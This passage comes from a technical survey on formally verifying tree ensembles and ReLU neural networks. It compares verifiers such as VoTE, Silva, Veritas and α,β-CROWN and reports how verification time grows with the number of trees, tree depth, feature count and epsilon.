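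If the bound is above zero, the property holds. If it isn't and some groups remain unmerged, the method returns "unknown" without a counterexample. Chen and colleagues estimate the distance to the nearest counterexample by repeating the check in a ten-step binary search over epsilon.

The resulting distances can be close to the exact distance or well below it. On the nine data sets of Chen and colleagues, the average distance for normally trained ensembles ranged from 66% to 100% of the exact distance. Devos and colleagues trained ensembles of the same sizes on seven of these data sets with their own choice of learning rates and got 46% to 92%.

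In theory, the user can keep adding levels until the bound is tight enough. With 200 trees and groups of two, eight levels would merge all the trees. But the method has to list and store all the cliques at one level before it can start the next, and their number grows exponentially. Devos and colleagues found that the method usually stalls after two or three levels. On a forestry data set, the fourth level needed more than 8 GiB of memory.

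The method accepts any box as the input region, not only the equal-sided box used for local robustness. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest letting one feature vary freely while the others stay fixed, to find features that can't change the prediction on their own. With more than two classes, the method compares the predicted class with one other class at a time, combining the trees of both and reversing the sign of one class's tree outputs. A digit classifier therefore needs nine comparisons per image, each on twice as many trees as one class has.

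### Splitting the region: VoTE and Silva

The verifiers VoTE and Silva use abstract interpretation to get a score range for the whole region. If the range is too wide to decide the property, they split the region and try again.

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, describes the loop VoTE uses to check a property over a region of inputs. VoTE first computes a range for the ensemble's output by adding up the lowest and highest reachable leaves of every tree. A separate property checker then answers "pass" if every output in the range satisfies the property, "fail" if none does, and "unsure" otherwise. After an "unsure", VoTE picks a tree and splits the region along the borders of that tree's leaves. The tree's output is constant within each part, so VoTE repeats the check on each part with one fewer tree to bound.

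In the example at epsilon 0.25, the scores range from −1 to 6, so the checker is unsure. VoTE splits on T1:

- Where x1 < 0.5, T1 outputs −1 and T3 can only output +3. The scores range from 1 to 3, a pass.
- Where x1 ≥ 0.5, T1 outputs +2. The scores range from 2 to 6, also a pass.

Three checks prove the property without going through all six leaf combinations. Splitting on T2 first would take five checks. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that the order of the trees can affect the running time, but VoTE takes them in the order the model file lists them.

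At epsilon 0.35, x2 can reach 0.55, which makes T3's −2 leaf reachable. Splitting on T1 settles only the part with x1 < 0.5, and splitting the rest on T2 settles the part with x2 < 0.3. Splitting what remains on T3 produces a part with x1 ≥ 0.6 and x2 ≥ 0.5, where the score is −1 and the check fails. By then VoTE has split on all three trees, so the range for that part is a single number and the check always gives a definite result.

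Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe VoTE as sound and complete. Each split uses up one tree, so the recursion is never deeper than the number of trees. VoTE follows each branch to its end before starting the next, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of trees. The parts produced by splitting are independent, so several processors can share the work.

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) introduced Silva, which works with sets of classes. For each part of the input region, Silva computes a score range for every class and discards any class that another is certain to beat. If four classes have ranges of 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4, it discards the second and fourth because the third always scores at least 5. If only the original class remains, that part of the region is safe. If the original class has been discarded,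 every input in that part is a counterexample, and Silva outputs the whole part. Otherwise, it splits the part along the leaves of the next tree.

Ranzato and Zanella prove that this procedure is complete for trees that test one feature at a time, since boxes can represent such tests exactly. For trees that test two features together, they suggest replacing boxes with octagons, which can also have diagonal sides.

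Silva also examines the parts most likely to contain a counterexample first. This saves time when a counterexample exists, but if the model is robust, Silva still has to process every part. Its published algorithm goes through the trees one at a time and keeps a list of all current parts, which can become very long. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes the process as stacking the trees to form a single tree, whose number of leaves explodes. If Silva reaches its time limit, it returns the classes it hasn't yet excluded. This result is still sound because it includes every class that an input in the region can get.

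Both tools are slow when the ranges are wide. Like the quick check, each range treats the unsplit trees as independent, so with many trees the ranges stay wide until the verifier has split on most of them. In the worst case, it visits every leaf combination. Checking ranges can still save a lot of time. An earlier version of VoTE listed every combination, and adding the range check cut the total time from 285 seconds to 1 second on a forest of 25 trees for detecting vehicle collisions.

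VoTE accepts any property for which someone can write a checker, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used this to verify ten properties of the collision-avoidance ensembles described earlier. Silva checks only whether the predicted class stays the same throughout a region. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) criticises Silva for supporting only attackers who can change each feature by up to a fixed amount, which the paper considers unrealistic.

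### Best-first search: Veritas

Devos and colleagues at KU Leuven introduced the verifier Veritas in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. Veritas treats verification as an optimisation problem, finding the lowest or highest score in a region, and solves it with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm.

Veritas builds leaf combinations one tree at a time. A partial combination has one leaf from each of the first few trees, and the boxes of these leaves must overlap. For each partial combination, Veritas adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to an estimate for the remaining trees. This estimate, called the heuristic, is the sum of the lowest leaf value from each remaining tree, counting only leaves that overlap the partial combination's box. Veritas always extends the partial combination with the lowest total.

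In the example at epsilon 0.25, the empty combination has a total of −1. Extending it with T1's leaves gives:

- T1's −1 leaf: the remaining trees contribute at least −1 and +3, because T3's +1 leaf no longer overlaps. The total is 1.
- T1's +2 leaf: the remaining trees contribute at least −1 and +1. The total is 2.

Both totals are positive, so a single extension proves the property. If the user wants the exact minimum, Veritas continues from T1's −1 leaf. It adds T2's −1 leaf and then T3's +3 leaf, which completes the combination, and the total stays at 1 throughout. It doesn't need to extend T1's +2 leaf, because no combination containing that leaf can total less than 2.

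The heuristic never overestimates what the remaining trees will contribute, because the leaves it considers include those that an input actually reaches. The lowest total in the queue is therefore a lower bound on the ensemble's score at any point in the search. A complete combination of leaves gives an upper bound on the minimum score, because every input in its box has that combination's score. The two bounds move towards each other and meet at the exact minimum if time and memory allow.

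Veritas can also multiply the heuristic by a weight between 0 and 1 to get complete combinations sooner. In a search for the highest score, this favors long partial combinations over short ones. Devos and colleagues state that with a weight of 0.5, for example, the true maximum is at most twice the score the search finds.

This guarantee can fail when leaves have negative values, as they usually do in boosted ensembles. Suppose one tree outputs −10 if x < 0 and 0 otherwise, and a second outputs 20 if x < 0 and 4 otherwise. The true maximum is 10. With a weight of 0.5, the search scores the left side as −10 + 0.5 × 20 = 0 and the right side as 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it goes right and returns 4. Twice that is only 8, which is below the true maximum. This has little practical effect, because Devos and colleagues prefer the bounds from the unweighted search and use the weighted one mainly to find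 examples quickly.

Veritas's total for a partial combination equals the lower end of VoTE's range for the corresponding part of the region. In the example, both get 1 for x1 < 0.5 and 2 for x1 ≥ 0.5. They search the parts in different orders. VoTE finishes one part before it moves to another, which keeps memory use low. Veritas moves to whichever part looks worst, so its overall bound improves steadily, but it has to keep all the unfinished parts in memory.

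In the worst case, the number of combinations Veritas visits still grows exponentially with the number of trees, as it does for merging, because Veritas has to extend every partial combination whose total is below the true minimum. Computing each new total also requires comparing a box with the leaves of all the remaining trees.

In practice, its average bound on the same seven data sets was 86% to 99.5% of the average exact distance, better than merging on every data set. It never used more than 150 MiB of memory in those experiments.

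Veritas can also compare two inputs by building two combinations side by side and maximising the difference between their scores. In principle, it accepts any constraint that it can check on a partial combination. Devos and colleagues used this with a model of football matches to ask when a backward pass raises the chance of scoring, constraining each action to have exactly one type. However, *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* reports that the current implementation for classifiers with several classes natively takes only box constraints, so the paper had to add linear ones for use in planning.

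Except for the solver-based methods, all these verifiers work by comparing the ends of intervals and adding up leaf values at each step. None of them solves a linear program, so each case takes less computation, as in the first toy example.

### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Recent tools mostly apply these search methods to new questions. One is whether a model is sensitive to chosen features, meaning that two inputs exist that differ only in those features but get different classes. If the chosen feature is a person's sex or race, such a pair is evidence of unfair treatment. In the three-tree example, (0.7, 0.2) scores 4 and (0.7, 0.5) scores −1, so the model is sensitive to x2. Unlike local robustness, sensitivity has no fixed starting input, so the verifier has to search the whole input space.

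*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) proves that sensitivity verification is NP-hard even for a single chosen feature and trees of depth three. The paper's solver-based tool encodes the ensemble in pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. This approach lies somewhere between SMT and MILP. The user can also require the model to be confident about both inputs, which excludes pairs that barely cross the boundary between the classes. In the paper's experiments, the tool was about ten times faster than the best existing ones.

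A single pair doesn't show how widespread the problem is, so Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the regions that contain such inputs. In the three-tree example, the thresholds divide the plane into nine regions. Only the three with x1 ≥ 0.6 are sensitive if we require that changing x2 alone shift the score by more than 2.5.

Their tool, XCount, represents the sum of the trees as an algebraic decision diagram, a compact graph that maps the outcomes of all the tests to a score. Like merging, this combines trees into one structure, which becomes harder as the ensemble grows. XCount therefore splits the problem into parts, counts each one, and estimates the size of their union, since the parts can overlap. The estimate is within a stated error of the true count, with a stated probability. Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 instances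 with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. They also cite a newer MILP encoding for sensitivity, which handles several classes and looks for pairs of inputs that resemble real data.

Abstract interpretation is also used to explain predictions. An explanation here is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. To test a candidate set, a verifier can fix those features, let the others vary freely, and check that the class never changes within the resulting box. *Finding minimum-cost explanations for predictions made by tree ensembles* (2023) searches for the lowest-cost set. This can take many checks, because a single prediction sometimes has more than 500,000 explanations from which no feature can be dropped, and only a small portion have the lowest cost.

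## How verification time grows with the number and depth of trees

Chen and colleagues combine the two worst-case limits described earlier. Verifying K trees with at most n leaves each and d features takes time proportional to at most the smaller of n^K, which grows exponentially with the number of trees, and (2Kn)^d, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Verifying trained models usually takes far less time than either limit, so the size at which verifiers start to run out of time has to be measured.

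### Handwritten digits: VoTE against Silva

In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran VoTE and Silva on the same tree ensembles, which Ranzato and Zanella had trained to test Silva. The ensembles classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. For each of roughly 10,000 test images, the tools had to decide whether changing any number of pixels by up to one grey level, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change the predicted digit. Each tool had 60 seconds per image on one core of an Intel Xeon Gold 6130 processor, in a machine with up to 384 GiB of memory.

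| Model | Trees | Depth | Time, Silva / VoTE (s) | Memory, Silva / VoTE (MB) | Unsolved images, Silva / VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 25 | 5 | 7 / 3 | 254 / 65 | 0 / 0 |
| Forest | 25 | 10 | 51 / 21 | 4,479 / 96 | 0 / 0 |
| Forest | 50 | 5 | 1,680 / 1,234 | 52,745 / 67 | 9 / 6 |
| Forest | 50 | 10 | 6,664 / 4,101 | 51,344 / 127 | 33 / 20 |
| Forest | 75 | 5 | 9,710 / 7,860 | 51,328 / 68 | 91 / 84 |
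| Boosted | 50 | 10 | 2 / 2 | 81 / 141 | 0 / 0 |
| Boosted | 75 | 5 | 2 / 2 | 69 / 68 | 0 / 0 |
| Boosted | 75 | 10 | 10 / 8 | 823 / 117 | 0 / 0 |
| Boosted | 100 | 10 | 136 / 83 | 9,591 / 155 | 0 / 0 |
| Boosted | 150 | 10 | 7,745 / 6,795 | 34,589 / 231 | 73 / 68 |

VoTE and Silva start to have problems at the same forest sizes. On the largest forest, VoTE was only 1.2 times faster than Silva, but it used 755 times less memory because it doesn't need to store all the current parts of the region.

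Low memory use makes it practical to verify many images at once. With 32 cores, VoTE finished the 75-tree forest in 296 seconds instead of 7,860, a 26.5-fold speedup, and used 104 MB. The number of unsolved images rose from 84 to 95, probably because the cores interfered with each other. Verifying images in parallel shortens the total time, but each image still gets one core for 60 seconds, so the hard images stay unsolved.

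For boosted trees of depth 10, VoTE's total time rose from 8 seconds with 75 trees to 83 with 100 and 6,795 with 150, or about tenfold for every 25 trees added. The true growth is steeper, because VoTE did not finish verifying 68 images for the largest model. Time grew even faster for random forests, where going from 25 to 50 trees of depth 5 multiplied it by about 400.

Depth had a smaller effect than the number of trees. With 25 trees, increasing the depth from 5 to 10 raised the time from 3 to 21 seconds. Forests of 25 trees of depth 10 and 50 trees of depth 5 both have at most 2²⁵⁰ leaf combinations, but the forest with 50 trees took almost 60 times as long. One likely reason is that deeper trees separate the digits more cleanly, so the predicted digit leads by a wider margin and VoTE's score ranges become conclusive sooner.

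### Why the limit seems to arrive suddenly

For the models in the table, adding at most 50 trees raises the number of unsolved images from zero to dozens. Steady exponential growth in verification time is enough to explain this. For example, if an image takes 0.1 seconds with 75 trees and the time grows tenfold for every 25 trees added, it takes 1 second with 100 trees, 10 seconds with 125 and 100 seconds with 150, which is over the time limit.

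Images also differ greatly in difficulty. In an earlier experiment with VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that a single image took 34% of the total time. The hardest images reach the limit first, while most are still solved quickly. Even in the 75-tree forest, VoTE left fewer than 1% of images unsolved.

Veritas has a similar threshold. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) reports a very large jump in Veritas's running time between 75 and 100 trees, for digit-classification forests of depth 10.

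### Depth and exact answers with Veritas

Devos and colleagues measured how depth affects the search for the highest score an ensemble can give within a region, a harder problem than checking local robustness. They trained boosted ensembles of 25 to 200 trees with XGBoost on four data sets. For each data set they generated 2,160 problems by restricting the features to random ranges, which left between 10% and nearly all of the leaves reachable. Veritas had 30 seconds and 4 GB of memory per problem on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-2600. The table gives the share of problems it solved exactly.

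| Data set | Features | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 | Depth 7 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 10 | 100% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 95.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Covertype (forestry) | 54 | 93.3% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 79.4% | 67.8% | 50.8% |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 33 | 78.3% | 52.5% | 36.9% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| Allstate (insurance) | 130 | 68.1% | 48.9% | 31.1% | 19.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

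Each figure averages over all ensemble sizes. The share declines similarly when the same problems are grouped by number of trees. From 25 to 200 trees, it falls from 100% to 86.7% for California housing, from 100% to 46.4% for Covertype, from 74.7% to 13.6% for Higgs and from 85.8% to 10.0% for Allstate.

Verification is easiest on the data set with the fewest features and hardest on the one with the most. However, it is much easier on Covertype than on Higgs, even though Covertype has more features. This may be because most of Covertype's features are yes-or-no columns, which offer only one useful threshold each.

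Devos and colleagues also measured the gap between Veritas's upper and lower bounds as a share of the upper bound. The gap was at most 50% in over 95% of cases on three data sets and in 69% on Higgs. Chen and colleagues' merging method achieved a gap that small in only 3% to 11% of cases on the same three data sets. A 50% gap is still wide. If the bounds are 5 and 10, the user knows that the score never exceeds 10, but not whether it can reach 7.

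Local robustness is easier to verify because few leaves are reachable within the small region around an input. On a digit classifier with 50 trees of depth 5, Veritas found a provably exact distance to the nearest counterexample in 99% of cases, given 10 seconds for each bound.

### Random forests on tabular data

The broadest test of forest size on tabular data is more recent. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) trained random forests on six data sets, including credit applications, card fraud and malware. The forests had 5, 11, 25, 56 or 125 trees, with a depth of 3, 4, 5, 7 or 9. The researchers verified the forests with the MILP encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues and the open-source solver SCIP, using one core of an AMD EPYC 7543 processor and a limit of 12 hours per run.

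Verification time grew "exponentially or with some large polynomial" in both the number of trees and their depth. Cutting the number of trees to a tenth made verification 10 to over 1,000 times faster. If the time grew as a fixed power of the number of trees, the exponent would range from one to slightly over three. This wide range suggests that no single formula fits all six data sets.

For each forest, Gerlach and colleagues searched for the epsilon at which attacks would reduce accuracy by about 10%, and the verification times include this whole search. On the larger or more complex data sets, deeper forests had a smaller epsilon, which shrinks the region to be checked and should make verification easier. Verifying them still took longer, so at a fixed epsilon the time would probably grow even faster with depth.

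### Forests and boosted trees

Gerlach and colleagues also compared eight ways of training ensembles, after tuning each one for accuracy and robustness. Verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the data set. Standard boosted trees were among the fastest to verify, while most kinds of forest took about ten times as long. But the tuned models differed in size, and Gerlach and colleagues could not determine how much of the gap came from size and how much from the way each method chooses its thresholds.

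Cascioli and colleagues found the same contrast on ten data sets. They took 10,000 test inputs per data set and searched around each one for a counterexample to local robustness, with limits of one minute per input and six hours per run. They used an Intel E3-1225 processor with 32 GiB of memory. On the five data sets below, they used the same epsilon for boosted ensembles and random forests. All the ensembles have 50 trees, with a depth of 6 for the boosted ones and 10 for the forests. Epsilon values are not comparable between data sets because the features lie on different scales.

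| Data set | Features | Epsilon | Boosted, MILP | Boosted, Veritas | Forest, Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 0.3 | 20 min | 1.1 min | 3.7 min |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 0.3 | 1.3 h | 1.2 min | 6.9 min |
| Vehicle | 101 | 0.15 | 2.4 h | 12 min | 43.6 min |
| Higgs | 33 | 0.08 | 3.7 h | 1.4 min | 59.8 min |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 51 | 0.08 | 2.7 h | 3.7 min | 3.0 h |

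Veritas took between 3 and 49 times as long on the forests as on the boosted ensembles. For the MILP solver, Cascioli and colleagues had to cut the forests to 25 trees, and the solver still reached the six-hour limit on six of the ten data sets. The comparison favours boosting, because a tree of depth 10 can have 16 times as many leaves as one of depth 6. Forests do usually need deeper trees, so the gap is realistic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of boosting.

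Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested forests and boosted ensembles of equal size with an older version of VoTE, which listed every leaf combination. The ensembles predicted vehicle collisions from six features. With 25 trees of depth 10, verification took 286 seconds for the forest and 69 for the boosted ensemble. At depth 15, the times were 1,651 and 511 seconds. Among ensembles of depth 10, the boosted ones consistently had fewer leaf combinations.

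Three properties of the models could explain why forests are harder:

- Because of the randomness in their training, the trees in a forest share fewer tests. Fewer leaf choices then conflict with each other, and more combinations remain possible.
- The boosted ensembles verified with VoTE came from CatBoost, whose default trees have fewer different tests than forest trees of the same depth, as noted earlier.
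- The later trees in a boosted ensemble often make only small adjustments. Once a verifier has fixed the first few trees, the rest can't move the score far. In a forest, every tree has equal weight, and the score range narrows slowly.

The last explanation is the most relevant to verifiers that use bounds, but none of these studies tested it separately.

Verification time also depends on the training data. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy copies of the collision examples to the training set, the time to verify a forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20 rose from 2,520 to 53,387 seconds. Without the noise, many branches ended well before the maximum depth.

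Boosted ensembles are usually quicker to verify than forests, but there are exceptions. In the first digit experiments with VoTE's range checks, a forest of 50 trees of depth 10 took 7,636 seconds and a boosted ensemble of the same size took 23,292. In the 2021 table, VoTE took 2 seconds to verify a boosted ensemble with the same number of trees, depth, training library and epsilon. A faster computer can't explain a difference of more than 10,000 times, because the forests' times in the two studies differ by at most a factor of about two. The researchers probably trained the boosted models with different settings. The type and size of an ensemble are therefore not enough to predict its verification time.

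### The effect of features and epsilon

Raising epsilon or letting more features vary brings more thresholds into the input region. Each tree then has more reachable leaves, and the number of leaf combinations across the ensemble can be as large as the product of the reachable-leaf counts of the individual trees.

In early digit-recognition experiments with VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani first let only the pixels in a 5-by-5 window change. They moved the window across the image one pixel at a time, which gave hundreds of small regions to check per image. They then let all 784 pixels change at once, which gave only one region per image. The total time rose from 88 to 7,636 seconds for forests of 50 trees of depth 10, and from 105 to 23,292 seconds for boosted ensembles of that size.

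Large ensembles with few features can be easy to verify even over wide regions. The aircraft collision-avoidance ensembles described earlier have 200 trees of depth 10 but only five features. For eight of the ten properties, VoTE needed about a second per model on one core. The other two took about half a minute and about ten minutes. On the digit images, the older version of VoTE could not list all the leaf combinations of five trees of depth 10 in 72 hours when every pixel could take any value.

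A large enough epsilon can shorten the run, however, because counterexamples become common and a search that heads for them finds one quickly. In the experiments of Cascioli and colleagues, Veritas handled 10,000 digit images in 1.1 minutes at an epsilon of 0.3, or about 76 grey levels. A counterexample existed for at least 87% of the test inputs of each boosted model. Their times therefore mostly measure how long it takes to find a counterexample, and proving robustness may take much longer. The slowest cases are probably those where epsilon is close to the distance of the nearest counterexample, because the verifier then has to rule out many combinations that almost change the class.

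### Are ensembles of practical size within reach?

Ensembles in use often have hundreds of trees, and some have thousands. Whether verifiers can handle them depends on what the user asks for.

Exact answers for hundreds of trees are possible in favourable cases, such as the aircraft ensembles. VoTE also decided over 99% of the digit images for 150 boosted trees, but with a very small epsilon of one grey level. Devos and colleagues call this the easiest setting, and they left VoTE and Silva out of their comparison partly because those tools had been tested only on it. For larger regions, the growth rate is discouraging. If the time for the boosted digit models kept growing tenfold for every 25 trees, 300 trees would take a million times as long as 150. This extrapolation is crude, but the growth would have to slow greatly for verification of such models to be feasible.

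Other exact methods also become slow at around this size. VeriGB, the SMT-based verifier introduced in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019), timed out on a noticeable share of digit images with 100 deep trees. On another data set, only 1% of its runs timed out, even for large models. Chen and colleagues measured the MILP solver's average time per input at 0.012 seconds on a small breast-cancer data set and 68 minutes on Higgs.

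Lower bounds take less time to compute. On a digit classifier with 200 trees trained to resist attacks, the merging method of Chen and colleagues took 12.6 seconds per image, while the MILP solver took about ten minutes. Merging proved 78% of the test images robust at an epsilon of 0.2, or 51 grey levels. Verifying a model of this size is therefore practical for users who need a guarantee for most inputs and can accept "unknown" for the rest. When Devos and colleagues gave Veritas 120 seconds to find the highest score over the whole input space, it also returned bounds for ensembles of up to 400 trees, though in two cases on the Allstate data it found no lower bound in time.

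Another option is to train the ensemble so that it is easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues compared their large-spread boosted ensembles with ordinary ones on the first 500 test inputs of each data set. On clothing images at the largest epsilon, verifying the large-spread ensemble took 4 seconds in total, about a thousandth of the time Silva needed for the ordinary one. On spam detection, with a limit on how many features may change, the large-spread ensemble took 2 seconds, while the MILP solver took 902 seconds on the ordinary one. The speedups may be larger, because the researchers stopped Silva and the MILP solver after 30 seconds per input.

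None of these experiments routinely produced exact answers for ordinary ensembles with a thousand or more deep trees and many features. Kantchelian and colleagues came closest with a 1,000-tree ensemble, but their solver was still branching after a day. Most studies used far smaller ensembles. Even with a limit of 1,800 seconds per instance, Naik and colleagues used at most 100 trees for their sensitivity counts, a harder task than checking robustness. The claim that practical ensembles can be verified therefore holds for some models with a few hundred trees, mainly when they have few features, when epsilon is small or when lower bounds are enough. For thousands of trees, it holds only for special structures such as decision stumps or large-spread ensembles.

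## How verifiers for neural networks search and where they stop

The leading verifiers for ReLU networks use branch and bound, as most tree verifiers do. Bounding the output takes more work than for trees, because a network's output varies within each linear piece and each layer's range depends on the layers before it.

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier of Katz and colleagues, is the field's usual starting point. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It stores the input and output of each ReLU as two variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a neuron only when repeated repairs have failed. Verifying the collision-avoidance networks originally took between seconds and days per instance, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that by 2026 three tools could solve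 all 186 instances of that benchmark within 116 seconds each. The best current tools mostly avoid solving linear programs and instead use bound propagation, which gets bounds with less computation.

### Interval bounds and the triangle

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper value for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. For the two-neuron network from the first section it happens to be exact, because each neuron depends on a different feature. Linear relaxation, explained below, can't improve on it there. A variant in which the neurons share a feature is harder:

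f(x1, x2) = 1.25 + 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2), with both features between −1 and 1.

The property is again that the output stays positive. The first neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1 and the second's from −2 to 2, so both are unstable. Interval arithmetic combines the first ReLU's lowest value, 0, with the second's highest, 2, and gives a lower bound of −0.75 on the output. No input produces both values, since the second ReLU reaches 2 only when x1 is 1. The true minimum is 0.25, at (0, 1), so the property holds.

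Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by recording how each neuron's output depends on its input. Suppose an unstable neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of max(0, z) runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex shape around it is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

- ReLU(z) ≥ 0
- ReLU(z) ≥ z
- ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

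The triangle is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the upper side is at −ul/(u − l). This error is 1 for a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 2, and 0.1 for one whose input ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. A stable neuron has no error, because its output is either always z or always 0.

The triangle is the tightest convex shape that considers only z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) get a tighter relaxation in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* by considering all the individual inputs to the neuron's weighted sum.

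### Propagating bounds backwards

CROWN, a method from 2018, turns these triangles into a bound on the network's output. To find a lower bound, it works from the output back to the features:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with a straight line. If its weight is negative, use the upper side of the triangle. If its weight is positive, use a line that lies below the ReLU.
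3. The result is linear in the previous layer's values, so repeat the replacement there, and continue until only the features remain.
4. Minimise this linear function over the box by setting each feature to whichever end of its range makes its term smallest.

The method needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the triangles. It can compute them for each neuron by running the same steps with that neuron in place of the output.

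The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. The triangle has two lower sides, α = 0 and α = 1, but a backward pass can use only one line per neuron. CROWN picks the slope by a fixed rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

In the example, the upper side for the second neuron is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1. Substituting both lines gives

f ≥ 0.25 + (2α − 0.5)·x1 − 0.5·x2.

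The minimum of the right-hand side over the box is −0.75 for α = 0 and −1.75 for α = 1. With α = 1/4 the x1 term disappears and the bound rises to −0.25. No other slope gives a higher bound, so the relaxation can't prove the property without a split.

The triangle relaxation can sometimes prove a property without splitting. In the example from Bunel and colleagues, where interval arithmetic gave a bound of −8, the two neurons receive x1 + x2 and −(x1 + x2). The upper sides of their triangles have opposite slopes, which cancel when the lines are added. This gives a bound of −4, the true minimum, which is enough to prove the property.

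### Splitting on a neuron or on a feature

Splitting on an unstable neuron removes all the relaxation error at that neuron, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) explains. In the example, splitting on the second neuron gives:

- Inactive (x1 + x2 < 0): the output is 1.25 + 2·ReLU(x1), which is at least 1.25.
- Active (x1 + x2 ≥ 0): the output is 1.25 + 2·ReLU(x1) − x1 − x2. With α = 1/2 the x1 terms cancel, leaving 1.25 − x2, which is at least 0.25.

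Both bounds are positive, so one split proves the property.

Splitting on the first neuron works less well. In the half where x1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x1, and the relaxed output is 0.25 + 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. Its minimum over the whole box is −1.75, but that occurs at x1 = −1, outside this half. β-CROWN accounts for the split by subtracting β·x1 from the function, for some β ≥ 0. This never raises the value where x1 ≥ 0, so the new minimum over the box is still a valid lower bound for that half. With β = 1.5, the x1 term disappears and the bound rises to −0.25, which leaves this half undecided until the verifier splits on the second neuron too.

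Here the verifier could have shrunk the box instead, because the first neuron's input is a single feature. For a neuron deeper in the network, the points in the box that satisfy the condition "input at least 0" usually form a region with a complicated shape, and β takes the condition into account with little computation. α,β-CROWN, which combines these methods, adjusts every α and β together.

The choice of which neuron to split matters, and verifiers spend some time on it. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes one verifier, based on the work of Bunel and colleagues, that computes quick bounds for each possible split and picks the split with the tightest bounds.

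The alternative is to cut the range of a feature in half. This shrinks the range and the triangle of every neuron that depends on the feature. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) suggests that splitting on features helps most when the smaller ranges leave far fewer neurons unstable. Halving every feature once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network, but 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Verifiers therefore tend to split on features when there are few and on neurons otherwise. *PREMAP* (2024), which approximates the set of inputs that lead to a given output, lets the user choose either kind of split but not both. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, combines the two.

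### Cutting planes and graphics processors

Cutting planes are extra inequalities that exclude points the relaxation allows but that correspond to no counterexample. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* presents BICCOS, a method that derives these inequalities from subproblems the verifier has already proved.

Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem with neurons A and C active and B inactive. Excluding only that combination adds nothing, because every other subproblem already differs from it in at least one of the three neurons. BICCOS therefore scores how much each neuron contributed to the proof and drops those that contributed little. If the proof still works without C, no counterexample can have A active and B inactive, whatever the state of C. This gives the cut p(A) − p(B) ≤ 0, where p is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive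 one. The cut can tighten the bounds in the rest of the search.

Another addition removes the already safe parts of a subproblem before splitting it further. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut problem size and running time by more than half when α,β-CROWN verified stability conditions for control systems.

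Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. The subproblems share the same network and differ only in their splits, so a GPU can bound a large batch of them at once. König compared five CPU verifiers and three GPU verifiers on the same ReLU networks, with an hour per instance and an epsilon of 0.012. On networks that classify digits, the best CPU verifier solved 1,799 of 2,500 instances and the best GPU verifier solved 2,247. On networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best CPU verifier solved 915 and the best GPU verifier solved 2,332.

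Most of the GPU verifiers' gain over the CPU verifiers on CIFAR-10 came from counterexamples. Together, the GPU verifiers found 2,262 counterexamples and 102 proofs, compared with 946 and 26 for the CPU verifiers. The comparison favours the GPU tools because each CPU tool had a single core and 3 GB of memory.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gives an idea of how much branching adds. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never branches. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, it proved 120 of the 121 malware-classification properties that the best tool could prove, but only 54 of 139 on the collision-avoidance networks. The malware networks are larger, with 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters against about 13,000 for the collision-avoidance networks.

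### What makes a network hard to verify

That contrast is further evidence that size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is a stronger example. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances in 2026. In some of them, only a single pixel can change, which probably leaves most neurons stable.

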